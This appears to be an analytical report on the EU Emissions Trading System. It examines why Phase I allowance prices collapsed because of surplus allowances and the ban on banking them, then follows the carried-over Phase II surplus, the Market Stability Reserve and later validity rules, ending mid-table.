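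Firms did use these routes. According to Ellerman and Joskow, firms saved every credit available at the end of 2007 for Phase II, moved some carbon-intensive production forward into 2007, and held back water behind hydroelectric dams for use in 2008. The price still stayed near zero because the surplus was too large for stocks of cement or reservoir water to absorb. It came to 378 million tonnes, more than two months of emissions from every plant in the system. Surrogate banking might have been enough to balance a market that was already nearly balanced, which seems to be the case Ellerman had in mind.

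### 378 million unused allowances

The EU's central transaction log records how many allowances each plant received, how much it emitted, how many allowances it surrendered, and which country had issued them. Ellerman and Trotignon used these records in *Cross-Border Trading and Borrowing in the EU ETS* to draw up accounts for the whole of Phase I.

| 2005–2007 | Million allowances |
|---|---|
| Authorised | 6,523 |
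| Surrendered in the country that issued them | 5,791 |
| Surrendered in another country | 354 |
| Total surrendered | 6,145 |
| Unused | 378 |

The unused allowances made up 5.8% of the total. That total is close to the figure of about 6.57 billion that the Commission gave in 2005 when it approved the last national plan (Mondo Visione, 2005).

A much lower figure for the surplus, 158 million allowances, comes from the same log. Plants that emitted less than their allocation had a total of 808 million allowances left over, and plants that emitted more were short by 650 million. But this calculation counts only the allowances that governments gave to plants at the outset and omits those they kept in reserve for new plants or for auctions. A Spanish power station that opened in 2006 and received a million allowances from the reserve would appear to have no allocation, so all its emissions would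 count as a shortage.

Adding the reserves brings the surplus to 378 million. It also moves Ireland and Greece from shortage to surplus, and cuts the combined shortage of the remaining four countries (the UK, Italy, Spain and Slovenia) from 229 million to 89 million. The reserves are the weakest part of the estimate, because Ellerman and Trotignon had to assume that governments issued all of them. If governments did not issue some of these allowances, fewer expired in companies' accounts than the estimate implies.

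Germany's withdrawal of about 70 million allowances accounts for another part of the 378 million. Its national plan let the government take back allowances from plants whose emissions were less than 60% of their allocation. The Commission had rejected this rule as an adjustment after the fact, but Germany challenged the decision in court and won in November 2007. Subtracting the 70 million leaves roughly 308 million, or 4.7% of the total, that could have expired in private hands. The withdrawal came far too late to prevent the price from collapsing, and it had little effect because it left a surplus of more than 300 million instead of creating a shortage.

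Some of the surplus came from emissions cuts rather than generous caps. Ellerman and Joskow cite an estimate that plants cut their emissions by 50 to 100 million tonnes in each of 2005 and 2006 in response to the allowance price. If that is right, between a quarter and a half of the unused allowances came from these cuts, which were made largely while the price was high. Firms had spent money on cuts that the cap turned out not to require.

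### Who was left holding them

Some allowances from every country expired unused, even those from countries whose emissions exceeded the allowances they had issued. British plants surrendered foreign allowances, including some from Poland and France, equal to 15.9% of everything the UK had issued, although the UK's emissions exceeded its total by only 10.4%. British allowances equal to the difference, 5.5% of the UK total, expired in the accounts of other British plants.

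Plants with a surplus could comply without trading, while those that were short had to obtain allowances. About 63% of the plants in Ellerman and Joskow's figures had a surplus in both 2005 and 2006, and most of the surpluses were small. In 2006, two thirds of all plants were within 10,000 allowances of their allocation, above or below. At €30, a surplus of 10,000 was worth €300,000, and a manager who kept it as cover for a busy year or a price rise was taking a considerable risk, perhaps without seeing it that way. At the average price of the last compliance year, the same surplus was worth €1,400, perhaps too little to justify the trouble of selling it.

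Ellerman and Trotignon similarly suggest that firms saved up allowances in 2005 and 2006, deliberately or not, and lost the motive to sell when the price collapsed. Others seem never to have considered trading. Malta's two plants took no part in cross-border trade, and in at least one year, 38 plants across the EU surrendered exactly as many allowances as they had received, although they had emitted less. They gave away 322,000 allowances this way.

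Some of the allowances had changed hands before they expired. Hungarian records suggest that about 240,000 Hungarian allowances expired in accounts abroad, and that 850,000 allowances from other countries expired in Hungary. The holders could have been traders, or firms that had bought too many. Public data at the time did not track individual allowances from first owner to last, so it remains unknown how many of the allowances that expired across the EU were still held by their original owners.

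If the plants with a surplus had all sold in early 2006, they would not have escaped the loss as a group, because their sales would have brought the price down sooner. Cheaper allowances might have led power companies to burn more coal and use up some of the surplus, but the rest would still have expired unused, so early selling mainly determined who bore the loss.

How much countries earned or spent on allowances depended heavily on when they traded. Ellerman and Trotignon calculated average prices of €20.18 for the 2005 compliance year, €9.57 for 2006 and €0.14 for 2007, with each year ending at the April deadline. About 65% of the net flow of allowances between countries took place in the 2007 compliance year, but it accounted for only 2% of the value. Poland was the largest net exporter, with 53 million allowances, but it earned only about €93 million because its registry opened late.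 The Czech Republic exported about half as many and earned €201 million. Germany earned slightly more than it spent, selling 2.6 million allowances in the first year and buying 32 million over the next two. These estimates assume that firms traded evenly through each compliance year, since the log records neither prices nor transaction dates.

### Borrowing within the phase

Firms short of allowances could gain from the falling price by borrowing from the next year's allocation and buying replacements later. Clauscentrale, a Dutch power plant owned by Essent, appears to have done this. It received 980,550 allowances a year and emitted 1.26 million tonnes in 2005. It covered all of those emissions with Dutch allowances, using about 281,000 more than its allocation for the year. In 2006 it used another 454,000 beyond that year's allocation. If it borrowed both amounts from the following years'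 allocations, it had only about 245,000 of its 2007 allowances left. All 1.72 million allowances it surrendered for 2007 came from 14 other countries.

The plant could have bought the extra Dutch allowances in the first two years and sold its whole 2007 allocation later, but Ellerman and Trotignon consider this unlikely. They found 69 other plants with the same pattern, and 475 in 19 countries under a looser test. Over 2005 and 2006, these 475 plants borrowed at least 53 million allowances, or 13% of the shortfall of all short plants. The true share must be higher, because the test would miss a plant that repaid its borrowing with allowances from its own country.

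Two large British coal plants covered their 2005 shortfalls differently. Drax was short by 6.2 million allowances and covered nearly three quarters of them with foreign allowances, which it had presumably bought. Ferrybridge was short by 3.6 million and used only British allowances. The next year, just 201,000 of the 8.8 million allowances Ferrybridge surrendered were British, which suggests that it had already used up its 2006 allocation. If it did borrow the whole 3.6 million from that allocation and replaced them a year later, it would have paid about €35 million at the average 2006 price, compared with €73 million at the average 2005 price.

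For the UK as a whole, the effect was large enough to appear in the national totals.

| Compliance year | Average price | UK net imports | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | €20.18 | 8.6 million | €173 million |
| 2006 | €9.57 | 28.7 million | €275 million |
| 2007 | €0.14 | 69.7 million | €10 million |

In 2005, foreign allowances covered only 30% of Britain's net shortfall. British firms still met their obligations, so they must have borrowed the other 70%. They rolled this debt forward through 2006 and repaid it in the last year of the trading period, when they could no longer borrow but allowances cost almost nothing. They spent about €458 million on imported allowances in total. Ellerman and Trotignon estimate that covering each year's shortfall as it arose would have cost at least €864 million.

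Most of that €406 million was a transfer to British buyers from sellers elsewhere. It was also the reward for betting that there would be no shortage. In April 2006, when firms had to decide how to cover their 2005 emissions, the price was at a record and some analysts expected it to go higher. If Phase I had ended short of allowances, a firm that had borrowed would have had to repay every borrowed allowance when each was worth €40 plus the price of a Phase II allowance, and it could not have borrowed from a later year.

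## How much of the price fall the ban explains

The price of a Phase I allowance fell from about €30 to ten cents because plants had more allowances than they needed and firms could not carry the spare ones into Phase II. Both causes were needed to push it that low. If firms could have kept their spare allowances, a rough calculation suggests that the price would have fallen only to somewhere between €11 and €19.

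Until late April 2006, Phase I allowances cost slightly more than Phase II allowances, so nobody would have gained by carrying them forward, and the ban did not hold the price down. The ban began to cost holders money when the Phase I price dropped below the Phase II price.

### The price that free banking would have supported

If firms could have freely banked Phase I allowances for use in Phase II, allowances from the two phases would have cost about the same, apart from interest. That common price would have been lower than the roughly €20 that traders paid for Phase II allowances in 2007, because the banked allowances would have added to Phase II supply.

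The 378 million unused Phase I allowances would not have added much to Phase II supply if banking had been allowed. The Phase II caps that the Commission approved came to roughly 2.08 billion allowances a year, or 10.4 billion over five years. The unused allowances equal 3.6% of that total, or 3.0% without the 70 million that Germany withdrew.

The events of April 2006 give a rough idea of how far an extra 3.6% would have lowered the price. Emissions in 2005 were about 4% below the number of allowances governments had distributed, according to Alberola and Chevallier, and the Phase II price fell by about a third when traders found out. That is a fall of about 8% for each 1% of surplus. The true response may have been weaker, because many traders had expected a shortage and so were surprised by more than 4%. It may have been stronger, because traders could expect governments to respond with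 smaller Phase II caps, which would have limited the fall.

| Assumed price fall per 1% of extra supply | Price fall from 378 million allowances | Resulting price, starting from €20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | €18.50 |
| 5% | 18% | €16.40 |
| 8% | 29% | €14.20 |
| 12% | 44% | €11.30 |

Interest for the year to December 2008 would lower the price by another 40 to 70 cents. Free banking would have left the price near zero only if each extra 1% of supply had cut the Phase II price by more than a quarter.

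The bank would probably have been larger than 378 million, because firms would have had a reason to keep cutting emissions in 2007. Ellerman and Joskow estimated that firms cut emissions by 50 to 100 million tonnes a year in 2005 and 2006. Another 100 million allowances would bring the bank to 4.6% of the Phase II cap. With a response of 8%, the price would then be about €12.60.

The Commission's condition that governments deduct banked allowances from their Phase II caps would have kept total supply unchanged. The Phase II price would therefore have stayed near €20, and a Phase I allowance would have cost about €19 after discounting for interest. All these figures describe what traders might have paid in 2007, before the recession reduced demand for allowances.

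### Alberola and Chevallier's test of the interest-rate rule

Alberola and Chevallier looked for the effect of the ban in daily prices for immediate delivery on the French exchange Powernext from 1 July 2005 to 31 May 2007. Their regression related each day's percentage price change to the interest rate, stock market returns, the shortage probability and official communications about the French and Polish plans. They then added oil prices, gas prices and temperature as a check. They ran the regression for the whole period and, to exclude the turbulent weeks around the first emissions reports, separately for the months up to 20 April 2006 and the months from 22 June 2006.

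They first tested Hotelling's rule, under which the price of a bankable allowance rises at the rate of interest. If the rule held, the coefficient on their interest-rate term would have been 1. Their estimate for the whole period was −0.003 (95% confidence interval about −0.03 to 0.03), and they also rejected the rule in both shorter periods. They concluded that Phase I prices did not adequately reflect the cost of cutting emissions, and that the ban had weakened the price signal.

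However, the rejection of the rule is poor evidence about the ban. Firms could bank freely within Phase I, so the rule should have applied between 2005 and 2007 whether or not allowances could be carried into 2008. The rule also concerns expected prices rather than actual ones. The buyer of a Phase I allowance could expect to earn interest on average even when the allowance would most likely end up worthless, so a long decline after repeated bad news is compatible with the rule.

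Alberola and Chevallier also mention that Helfand and colleagues rejected the same rule for US sulfur dioxide allowances, which firms could bank without limit. If the rule fails even with unlimited banking, its failure in Europe cannot show what a ban on banking does.

Alberola and Chevallier may also have been wrong to test against a value of 1. In the theory, the interest rate multiplied by the price equals the expected price change in euros, but they used the percentage change, which should equal the interest rate alone.

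They also found that the price rose more, or fell less, when the shortage probability was higher. This relationship was statistically significant only after April 2006, which they took as a sign that traders were learning. *Banking and Borrowing in the EU ETS*, a companion paper, reports a similar relationship. But the probability is calculated from the December 2007 futures price, which moved closely with the price they were trying to explain. A link between the two is therefore unsurprising and does not show that the ban lowered the price.

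### The French and Polish announcements

The most direct test examined the French and Polish reversals on banking. Alberola and Chevallier gave each country a variable equal to 1 on days when its government and the Commission exchanged official communications about its Phase II plan, and 0 otherwise. The French variable equals 1 on about ten days between 28 September 2006 and 26 March 2007.

In the 2007 version of the study, the French variable had a significant positive coefficient. Over the whole period, daily price changes were about 2.2 percentage points higher on the days it marked, and in the sample after the April break they were 3.1 points higher. The Polish variable had no significant effect. Alberola and Chevallier concluded that the French ban helped explain the low prices at the end of Phase I.

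The coefficient is positive, but it should have been negative if traders had learned on those days that French firms would lose their spare allowances, because the price should then have fallen by more than usual. Alberola and Chevallier write that the ban contributed to the decline of price changes towards zero, but the price was falling by an average of 1.7% a day in their later sample, so a change closer to zero means a slower fall.

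The communications also dealt with whole national plans, including the Phase II caps, rather than banking alone. News of a smaller cap could raise the Phase I price slightly, because a firm short of Phase I allowances would owe Phase II allowances as well as the penalty. With a shortage probability of 7%, as in January 2007, each €1 added to the Phase II price would have added about 7 cents to a Phase I allowance costing €3.85. That is nearly 2%, similar in size to the French coefficient for the whole period.

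Chevallier's 2008 doctoral thesis, *The European carbon market (2005-2007)*, extended the study to 17 December 2007 and split the communications into three kinds: plan submissions, further information, and Commission decisions. Submissions and decisions now had significant positive coefficients for both countries over the whole period, while further information did not. Alberola and Chevallier (2009) likewise report that both the French and the Polish decisions help explain the low prices.

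The added Polish result only weakly supports that conclusion. The Commission decided on both plans on 26 March 2007, so the French and Polish decision variables mark the same day and cannot separate the two countries' effects. In the sample after the April break, both have the same coefficient, equivalent to a price rise of about 14%. A variable for a single day also picks up anything else that moved the price that day. Daily price changes in this sample had a standard deviation of about 9%, so a 14% rise was not unusual.

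Percentage changes are also a poor measure when the price is close to zero. The largest daily change in Chevallier's data exactly matches a move from 3 cents to 5 cents. Chevallier gave such moves more weight by adding the second half of 2007. The interest-rate coefficient for the period after the April break also changed from −0.19 in the earlier version to 0.53 in the thesis, although both versions reject the rule.

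The two reversals came too late to have played a larger role. France submitted its first Phase II plan five months after the price began to fall, and withdrew it two months later. Traders could have guessed in April 2006 that France would change its mind, but Alberola and Chevallier offer no evidence that they did, and the emissions reports of that week are enough to explain the fall.

The reversals could in principle have contributed to the second decline, which began in the autumn of 2006. If France had kept its rule, its firms could have held back some spare allowances instead of selling them. But French plants had only 19 million spare allowances in 2005, or under 60 million over three years at that rate. Even if Polish firms had held back twice as many, the market would still have had more than 200 million allowances that nobody could use after the deadline, and their price would still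 have fallen to zero. The important factor was the ban in the EU as a whole, which most governments had chosen before the price rose to €30. Because that ban hardly changed during the period studied, an event study cannot measure its effect.

### Whether the price followed the cost of cutting emissions

Hintermann (2010), in *Allowance price drivers in the first phase of the EU ETS*, asked how much of the price's rise and fall the cost of cutting one more tonne explained. Hintermann derived a price model that assumed an efficient market, then relaxed that assumption in steps, for example by letting prices adjust with a delay. The results suggest that this cost did not drive prices at first, but that the market largely corrected this after governments reported 2005 emissions.

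Alberola and Chevallier seem to say the opposite about the later period, but they apply a different standard, efficiency across both phases. A price near zero can be correct within Phase I, because when there are surplus allowances, cutting another tonne saves nobody money. But the same price is inefficient across both phases, because a tonne that costs €5 to cut in 2007 could replace one that costs €20 to cut in 2008.

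Hintermann's result also suggests that the starting price of €30 may have been too high for the emissions of the time. If so, part of the fall was a correction, and neither the ban nor the surplus alone would explain the size of the fall.

In *Carbon Price Drivers*, Creti, Jouvet and Mignon (2011) used futures prices from June 2005 to December 2010 to look for a stable long-run relationship between the allowance price and its likely causes, such as energy prices and economic activity. They found one in Phase II, but in Phase I only when they allowed for a break in 2006. This fits Hintermann's account that traders began to price allowances differently once they had real emissions figures.

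### Futures that spanned the ban

The clearest statistical evidence of the ban's effect is that the two phases' prices separated. Milunovich and Joyeux, cited by Creti and colleagues, found that contracts for December 2006 and December 2007 kept a stable long-run relationship with the Phase I price, but the contract for December 2008 did not. Chevallier found that the normal link between the spot price and the December 2008 futures price did not hold from October 2006 onward.

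Under the cost-of-carry relationship, the futures price equals today's price plus interest. Chevallier found that the gap between the Phase I price and the December 2008 futures price helped to predict price changes before April 2006, and took this as evidence that the relationship held then. But Phase II allowances were cheaper than Phase I allowances at the time, and under the cost of carry they should have been more expensive. The two prices probably moved together because traders used the same news about emissions to value allowances in both phases.

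Daskalakis's *Temporal Restrictions on Emissions Trading* examined a cost the ban imposed on buyers of later allowances. Suppose a power company sold electricity in 2006 for delivery in 2008 and wanted to fix its allowance costs. With free banking, it could have bought an allowance and kept it. Under the ban, it had to buy a futures contract from a seller who promised an allowance that did not yet exist. Likely sellers were firms that expected to have spare allowances but did not yet know how many they would receive in Phase II, so they could demand extra payment for the risk, called a risk premium.

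Daskalakis measured this premium as the futures price during Phase I minus the market price when the contract later expired.

| Contract | Average premium | Share of the futures price | Days with a negative premium, out of 624 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | €4.96 | 22% | 44 |
| December 2009 | €6.45 | 29% | 11 |
| December 2010 | €7.34 | 33% | 2 |

The share averages about 28% across the three contracts. A power company that bought a million allowances for December 2008 would have paid about €5 million more than they turned out to be worth.

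Payment for risk probably does not explain the whole difference. Each contract has only one final price, so all 624 of its daily premiums depend on the same outcome. All three contracts expired after the financial crisis had begun, when allowances were cheaper than buyers in 2006 could have expected. Daskalakis's method cannot distinguish whether a buyer who paid €20 for an allowance later worth €15 paid the extra €5 for safety or failed to foresee a recession.

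The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence for the size of its effect. Once Phase II began and firms could hold its allowances, the same three contracts followed the current price closely. Viteva's doctoral thesis on how the carbon market reacted to announcements gives another reason for caution. Traders responded rationally to news about the system's rules but seemed unable to judge accurately what banking and borrowing meant for futures with different delivery dates.

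If the ban caused all of the 22% premium on the December 2008 contract, free banking would have removed it, and the estimate of the price under free banking should start from €15.60 instead of €20. With a price response of 8% per 1% of supply, the estimate is then about €11. Even with the strongest response in the earlier table, it is nearly €9.

### Too little investment, or too much

A price of ten cents matters mainly because firms stop investing in emissions cuts. Ehrhart, Hoppe and colleagues (2005) argued in *The Role of Auctions and Forward Markets in the EU ETS*, before the price fell, that combining generous allocation with a ban on banking would be costly. In their simulation game, players invested too little in the first phase, then too much during a price peak in the second.

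The actual market only partly matched the game. The Phase I price ended near zero, but after more than a year at prices high enough to make power companies switch fuels. Prices also did not peak at the start of Phase II. Allowances cost €23.40 in the spring of 2008, less than the Phase I record set two years earlier.

One likely reason is that firms could trade allowances for December 2008 throughout Phase I. Ehrhart and colleagues had found that forward markets, together with auctions, gave players more reliable price signals and more efficient outcomes. A company planning a new boiler in 2007 could see that emissions would cost about €20 a tonne from the following year, whatever a Phase I allowance cost. The game also doesn't independently support the efficiency losses that Schleich and colleagues reported from a simulation, because the same four researchers wrote both papers.

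Later theory suggests that a ban can even increase early investment. Slechten (2013), in *Intertemporal links in cap-and-trade schemes*, modelled two periods in which equipment bought in the first also reduces emissions in the second. Suppose a firm has exactly enough allowances for the first period but expects to be 10 short in the second. It must order a new boiler now, which will save the same number of tonnes in each period. Under a ban, the firm needs a boiler that saves 10 tonnes a period. With banking, it can choose one that saves 5 and carry the 5 allowances this frees in the first period into the second.

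If other firms have no use for the firm's spare first-period allowances, the ban leads to total cuts of 20 tonnes, compared with 10 if banking is allowed. The ban is more expensive for the firm, but society may still gain if the regulator has issued too many allowances. Slechten (2011) showed in an earlier version of the paper that banning trade between periods can reduce the total social cost when the number of allowances differs from the best level of emissions.

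The ban's effect on a measure to cut emissions therefore depended on how long the measure lasted. Burning gas instead of coal in 2007 saved only Phase I allowances, so power companies lost almost all reason to switch. A new boiler would save Phase II allowances for years, and the ban kept the price of those allowances up by keeping 378 million old ones out of Phase II. Firms could still have underinvested if they ignored the futures price, doubted that it would last, or feared that the government would reduce their later allocation.

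Perino and Willner (2017), in *Why the EU Market Stability Reserve deters long-term low-carbon investments*, found that the reserve, a later restriction on moving allowances through time, had the opposite effect. By delaying the issue of allowances, it shifts investment towards short-term emissions cuts and deters long-term projects. The difference makes sense because the delay makes allowances scarcer early on and more plentiful later, whereas the Phase I ban left a surplus in the early years and kept it out of the later ones. Perino and Willner stress that their results depend heavily on how firms form expectations about future prices.

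### Dividing the fall between the surplus and the ban

The surplus probably caused most of the price fall in April 2006, while the ban caused most of the decline after September 2006. In the week after 24 April 2006, Phase I allowances fell by about €15 and Phase II allowances by about €10. Phase II allowances did not expire in 2007, so about two thirds of the Phase I fall would probably have happened without the ban. From September 2006 to the autumn of 2007, the Phase I price fell from above €15 to ten cents, while the price for delivery in December 2008 ended near €20. Without the ban, traders would have bought Phase I allowances to use in 2008, which would have prevented most of this decline.

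Free banking would have prevented about €11 to €19 of the full €30 fall, or between a little over a third and just under two thirds. The surplus accounts for more than the remainder, because without it the price would not have collapsed at all. The shares therefore depend on whether one imagines removing the ban or the surplus.

The law and the futures prices establish that the ban separated the two phases' prices and that the surplus made leftover Phase I allowances worthless. Any estimate of how much higher the Phase I price would have been with banking is an inference, and it depends most on how strongly the Phase II price would have reacted to extra supply. Alberola and Chevallier's announcement tests do not narrow the range of estimates, and they do not show that the French and Polish reversals lowered the price.

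## The surplus carried from 2012 into 2013

Phase II also ended with more allowances than firms needed, but this time the law let them keep the surplus. In 2013 the EU replaced 1,749,540,826 leftover Phase II allowances with the same number of Phase III allowances. This was more than four times the number that had expired at the end of Phase I. The price fell to about €4 and stayed low for years, but it never came close to zero.

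### How the EU converted the allowances

When the EU rewrote Article 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003) in 2009, it kept governments' duty to replace allowances left over from Phase II. The new wording made allowances issued from 2013 onward valid for eight-year periods. Four months into each period, national authorities had to cancel any older allowances that were no longer valid, and governments had to give the holders new ones, so holders lost nothing when their allowances expired.

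*Commission Regulation (EU) No 389/2013* set out the steps for the first such conversion. Firms had until 30 April 2013 to surrender allowances for their 2012 emissions. Administrators then carried out clearing transactions, which settled the Kyoto units that countries owed one another for allowances traded across borders. Within ten working days of those transactions, the EU's central registry had to delete every 2008–2012 allowance still in a user's account and issue an equal number of 2013–2020 allowances to the same account.

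A steelmaker with 100,000 spare Phase II allowances would thus have received 100,000 Phase III allowances without applying for them. It would not have had to prove that it had cut its emissions, a proof the Commission would have required of French and Polish firms in 2008. The same applied to a bank that had bought its allowances the week before.

Two obstacles that had discouraged banking in 2008 were gone by 2013. Phase III had a single EU-wide cap, so no government had to take replacement allowances out of its national cap. The EU also issued the replacements on top of the Phase III cap instead of deducting them from it.

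### Counting the surplus

The figure of 1,749,540,826 comes from the European Commission's yearly notices on the number of allowances in circulation. *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2019* (2020) calls it the "banking total" and defines it as all allowances issued during Phase II that had not been surrendered or cancelled. The latest notice, *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026), gives the same number and confirms that the EU deleted these allowances and created an equal number in Phase III.

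The surplus arose because the recession reduced industrial emissions and firms used about 1.1 billion offset credits in place of allowances. These credits came from emission-cutting projects, mostly outside the EU. The surplus equalled about 17% of the Phase II caps, compared with 5.8% for the unused allowances of Phase I. Plants in the system emitted 1,895 million tonnes in 2013, according to the European Commission (2014), so the converted allowances could have covered about eleven months of emissions.

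Many accounts give a surplus of about two billion instead. In a May 2013 announcement reproduced by Mondo Visione, the Commission said that the surplus had grown from some 950 million at the end of 2011 to almost two billion a year later. This wider measure includes Phase III allowances sold before that phase began. The European Investment Bank sold 200 million of them in 2011 and 2012 to raise money for NER300, an EU programme that funds low-carbon technology, and governments auctioned others. Buyers did not need to convert these allowances, because they were already valid for 2013–2020.

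| Measure | Million allowances | Phase III allowances included? |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus at the end of 2011 | about 950 | Few or none |
| Phase II allowances converted in 2013 | 1,749.5 | No |
| Wider surplus at the end of 2012 | almost 2,000 | Yes, those sold early |
| Surplus at the end of 2013 | more than 2,100 | Yes |

The second figure is the right one for judging what the carry-over rule did. If the EU had applied the Phase I rule again, about 1.75 billion allowances would have expired, but the Phase III allowances that authorities had sold early would have kept their value.

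### Two price paths

*A General Equilibrium Approach to Carbon Permit Banking* (Dubois, Sahuc and Vermandel, 2025) gives a price for each year since the market opened. The first two phases differ most in their prices for the last year of each phase and the year after it.

| Year of the phase | Phase I (from 2005) | Phase II (from 2008) |
|---|---|---|
| First | €21.80 | €20.00 |
| Second | €17.30 | €13.20 |
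| Third | €0.70 | €14.30 |
| Fourth | – | €12.90 |
| Fifth | – | €7.40 |
| First year of the next phase | €20.00 | €4.30 |

At the second boundary, between 2012 and 2013, the allowance price kept falling, from €7.40 to €4.30. A firm could cover its 2013 emissions with either a converted allowance or a new one, so nobody had reason to pay more for one than for the other. At the first boundary, the price had risen from €0.70 to €20 because allowances left over from 2007 could not be converted into 2008 allowances.

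The value of an allowance at the final deadline explains the difference. A spare Phase I allowance was then worth nothing, but a spare Phase II allowance became a Phase III allowance. A firm that was short in Phase II would have paid a €100 penalty and still owed an allowance. Leaving interest aside, and writing q for the shortage probability,

P(Phase II) = q × (€100 + P(Phase III)) + (1 − q) × P(Phase III)

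which simplifies to

P(Phase II) = P(Phase III) + q × €100

By early 2013 the surplus was well over a billion allowances, so q was practically zero. The second term disappeared, as it had in Phase I, but the first remained. An allowance cost less than €4 when the Commission announced that the surplus had doubled, according to the legal news service Out-Law. *Reduction in free allowances for phase 3 of the EU ETS* (2013), by the French climate institute I4CE, reports a price of just under €5 in September 2013.

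At the end of each phase, when traders could be almost certain of a surplus, allowances cost about €0.10 in Phase I, which banned carry-over, and about €4 in Phase II, which allowed it. A price above zero earlier in Phase II would have been weaker evidence that banking mattered, because Phase I allowances also kept some value while a shortage was possible, even though they were going to expire.

Carry-over tied the price of allowances to what traders expected them to be worth later, but it did not guarantee any particular price, and in 2013 traders did not expect much. For example, a holder who wanted a return of 10% a year and expected a price of €8 in 2020 would have paid about €4.10 in 2013. The 2020 price was €24.40, so anyone who bought at €4.30 in 2013 and held until 2020 earned about 28% a year. Either traders had not foreseen how much the EU would tighten supply, or they demanded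 a very high return for the risk of waiting.

The price also depended on what traders thought politicians would do. In 2013 the Commission was asking governments and the European Parliament to postpone auctions of 900 million allowances, and the outcome was uncertain. Holders of converted allowances stood to gain if the postponement was approved. If those allowances had been due to expire, a decision about later auctions could not have given them any value.

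### Weather and other passing shocks

Banking should also make the price less sensitive to temporary changes in emissions. Suppose a cold winter raises emissions by 20 million tonnes. Firms with banked allowances can use 20 million of them and save a little more in the next mild winter. The total number of allowances they need over the years hardly changes, so the price need not change much either. If allowances expire in a few months, there may be no mild winter before the deadline to offset the cold one.

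Firms could not use Phase III allowances to cover 2012 emissions, but they could use allowances they had meant to save for Phase III. Hintermann, Peterson and Rickels call this "quasi-borrowing" in *Price and Market Behavior in Phase II of the EU ETS*. The ban on borrowing had no practical effect at the 2012–2013 boundary because firms already had more allowances than they could use.

The studies they reviewed mostly support this explanation. Hintermann found a significant link between weather and prices in Phase I. For Phase II, one study found no significant effect of daily temperature, and two others found none for weather-related changes in electricity use. However, Rickels and colleagues found that fuller Nordic reservoirs lowered the allowance price in Phase II, which fits less well because a wet year is also a temporary shock. Another study found no effect of hydropower, but it excluded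 Scandinavia and measured production instead of reservoir levels.

Dubois and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a model of the whole economy fitted to monthly EU data. When they applied the same economic shocks to a version without banking, most variables fluctuated far more than they had in reality. This supports the idea that stored allowances absorb shocks, provided the model describes firms' behaviour fairly well.

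### What the carried-over stock cost

The allowance price stayed between €4 and €8 from 2013 to 2017. At that level, firms had little reason to invest in cutting emissions, and governments earned little from auctions. Governments auctioned about 5.2 billion allowances for 2013–2019, so each €1 drop in the average price cost them about €5.2 billion.

The carried-over stock contributed to these low prices, but it was probably not the only cause. The Commission's 2020 notice gives the figures needed to draw up an account for the first seven years of Phase III.

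| 2013–2019 | Million allowances |
|---|---|
| Carried over from Phase II | 1,749.5 |
| New supply, including 450 million offset credits | + 13,127.4 |
| Withheld by the authorities | − 1,297.1 |
| Used for emissions or cancelled | − 12,194.3 |
| Bank at the end of 2019 | 1,385.5 |

From 2013 to 2019, emissions were 933 million tonnes below the supply of new allowances, counted before any were withheld. So even if all Phase II allowances had expired, Phase III would have had a growing surplus of its own by 2019 unless the authorities had held allowances back. A ban on banking in 2012 would have raised the price, since traders also look beyond 2019, but it might not have kept the price high throughout the phase.

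The authorities withheld nearly 1.3 billion allowances in two steps. They first took 900 million out of the 2014–2016 auctions, planning to sell them later, but then placed them in the Market Stability Reserve instead. The reserve began operating in January 2019 and received another 397 million allowances that year. Each year the Commission counts the unused allowances in circulation. If there are more than 833 million, governments auction fewer new allowances and put the withheld ones in the reserve. If there are fewer than 400 million, the reserve releases some for auction.

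Once the authorities had reduced supply in this way, firms needed banked allowances to cover their emissions. From 2013 to 2019, emissions exceeded the new supply that reached the market by 364 million tonnes. The Austrian research institute WIFO (2022) found that emissions exceeded each year's actual supply, which it calls the effective cap, in all but two years. From 2013 to 2025, according to the Commission's latest figures, emissions exceeded new supply by 725 million tonnes. Firms covered the difference from the bank, which shrank from 1.75 billion to 1.02 billion allowances.

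Carry-over therefore did let firms emit more than the new allowances they received covered, as in the two-period example at the start of this report. But emissions exceeded the new supply because the authorities had cut that supply below the original cap. Without those cuts, and with the same emissions, the bank would have grown to about 2.7 billion allowances by the end of 2019.

The price recovered before the bank had shrunk much. It rose from €5.80 in 2017 to €15.50 in 2018 and €24.70 in 2019, although firms still held about 1.65 billion allowances at the end of 2018, only 6% fewer than the EU had converted in 2013. In March 2018, the EU adopted a law that doubled the reserve's intake for 2019–2023, from 12% to 24% of the allowances in circulation, and that would invalidate some of the allowances in the reserve from 2023. The timing suggests that traders responded to the prospect of fewer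 allowances in the 2020s, though fuel prices and economic growth may also have contributed.

### Saving one allowance can remove another

The reserve leaves banked allowances in their owners' accounts and reduces future auctions. A firm can still use an allowance saved today to cover a full tonne later, but the smaller auctions offset part of the surplus that the market as a whole carries over.

When more than 1,096 million allowances are in circulation, the reserve takes in 24% of the total over the following year. If firms save an extra 100 allowances, governments auction 24 fewer. This leaves 76 extra in circulation, and if firms keep holding them, governments auction about 18 fewer the next year. The extra 100 allowances reduce new supply by a total of about 42 after two years and about 75 after five.

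The effect is stronger when the total is between 833 million and 1,096 million, because the reserve then takes in the whole amount above 833 million. The total was in this range at the end of 2025, so governments must auction about 190 million fewer allowances over the 12 months from September 2026. If firms had held another million allowances, governments would have had to auction another million fewer.

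Since 2023, the EU has invalidated withheld allowances when the reserve holds more than a set limit, which is now 400 million. Only the allowances above that limit are invalidated. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reports that the total so far is more than 3 billion. That is far more than the surplus carried over from Phase II, although many of these allowances would have been in excess for other reasons.

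The EU thus honoured the old allowances and later destroyed new ones that it had not yet auctioned. Firms that had saved allowances gained when the price rose. Governments had fewer allowances to auction to the firms that had to buy them, though at a higher price.

### Allowances without an expiry date

The 2009 rule would have required another conversion in 2021, when the first eight-year period ended, but the EU changed Article 13 again in 2018. Allowances issued from 2013 onward are now valid indefinitely. This includes the allowances that replaced the Phase II surplus, because they count as issued in 2013.

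Allowances issued from 2021 onward also carry a mark showing the ten-year period in which the EU issued them, and they are valid only for emissions from the first year of that period onward. This prevents firms from borrowing allowances from the next period. In early 2021, firms still had to cover their 2020 emissions and could already buy allowances issued for the new period. Without the rule, a firm short of allowances for 2020 could have used the new ones and put off its shortage by a year. An allowance from 2020, however, can cover emissions in 2021 or any later year.

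| Issued in | Can cover emissions in | What happened, or will happen, to leftovers |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | 2005–2007 | Expired |
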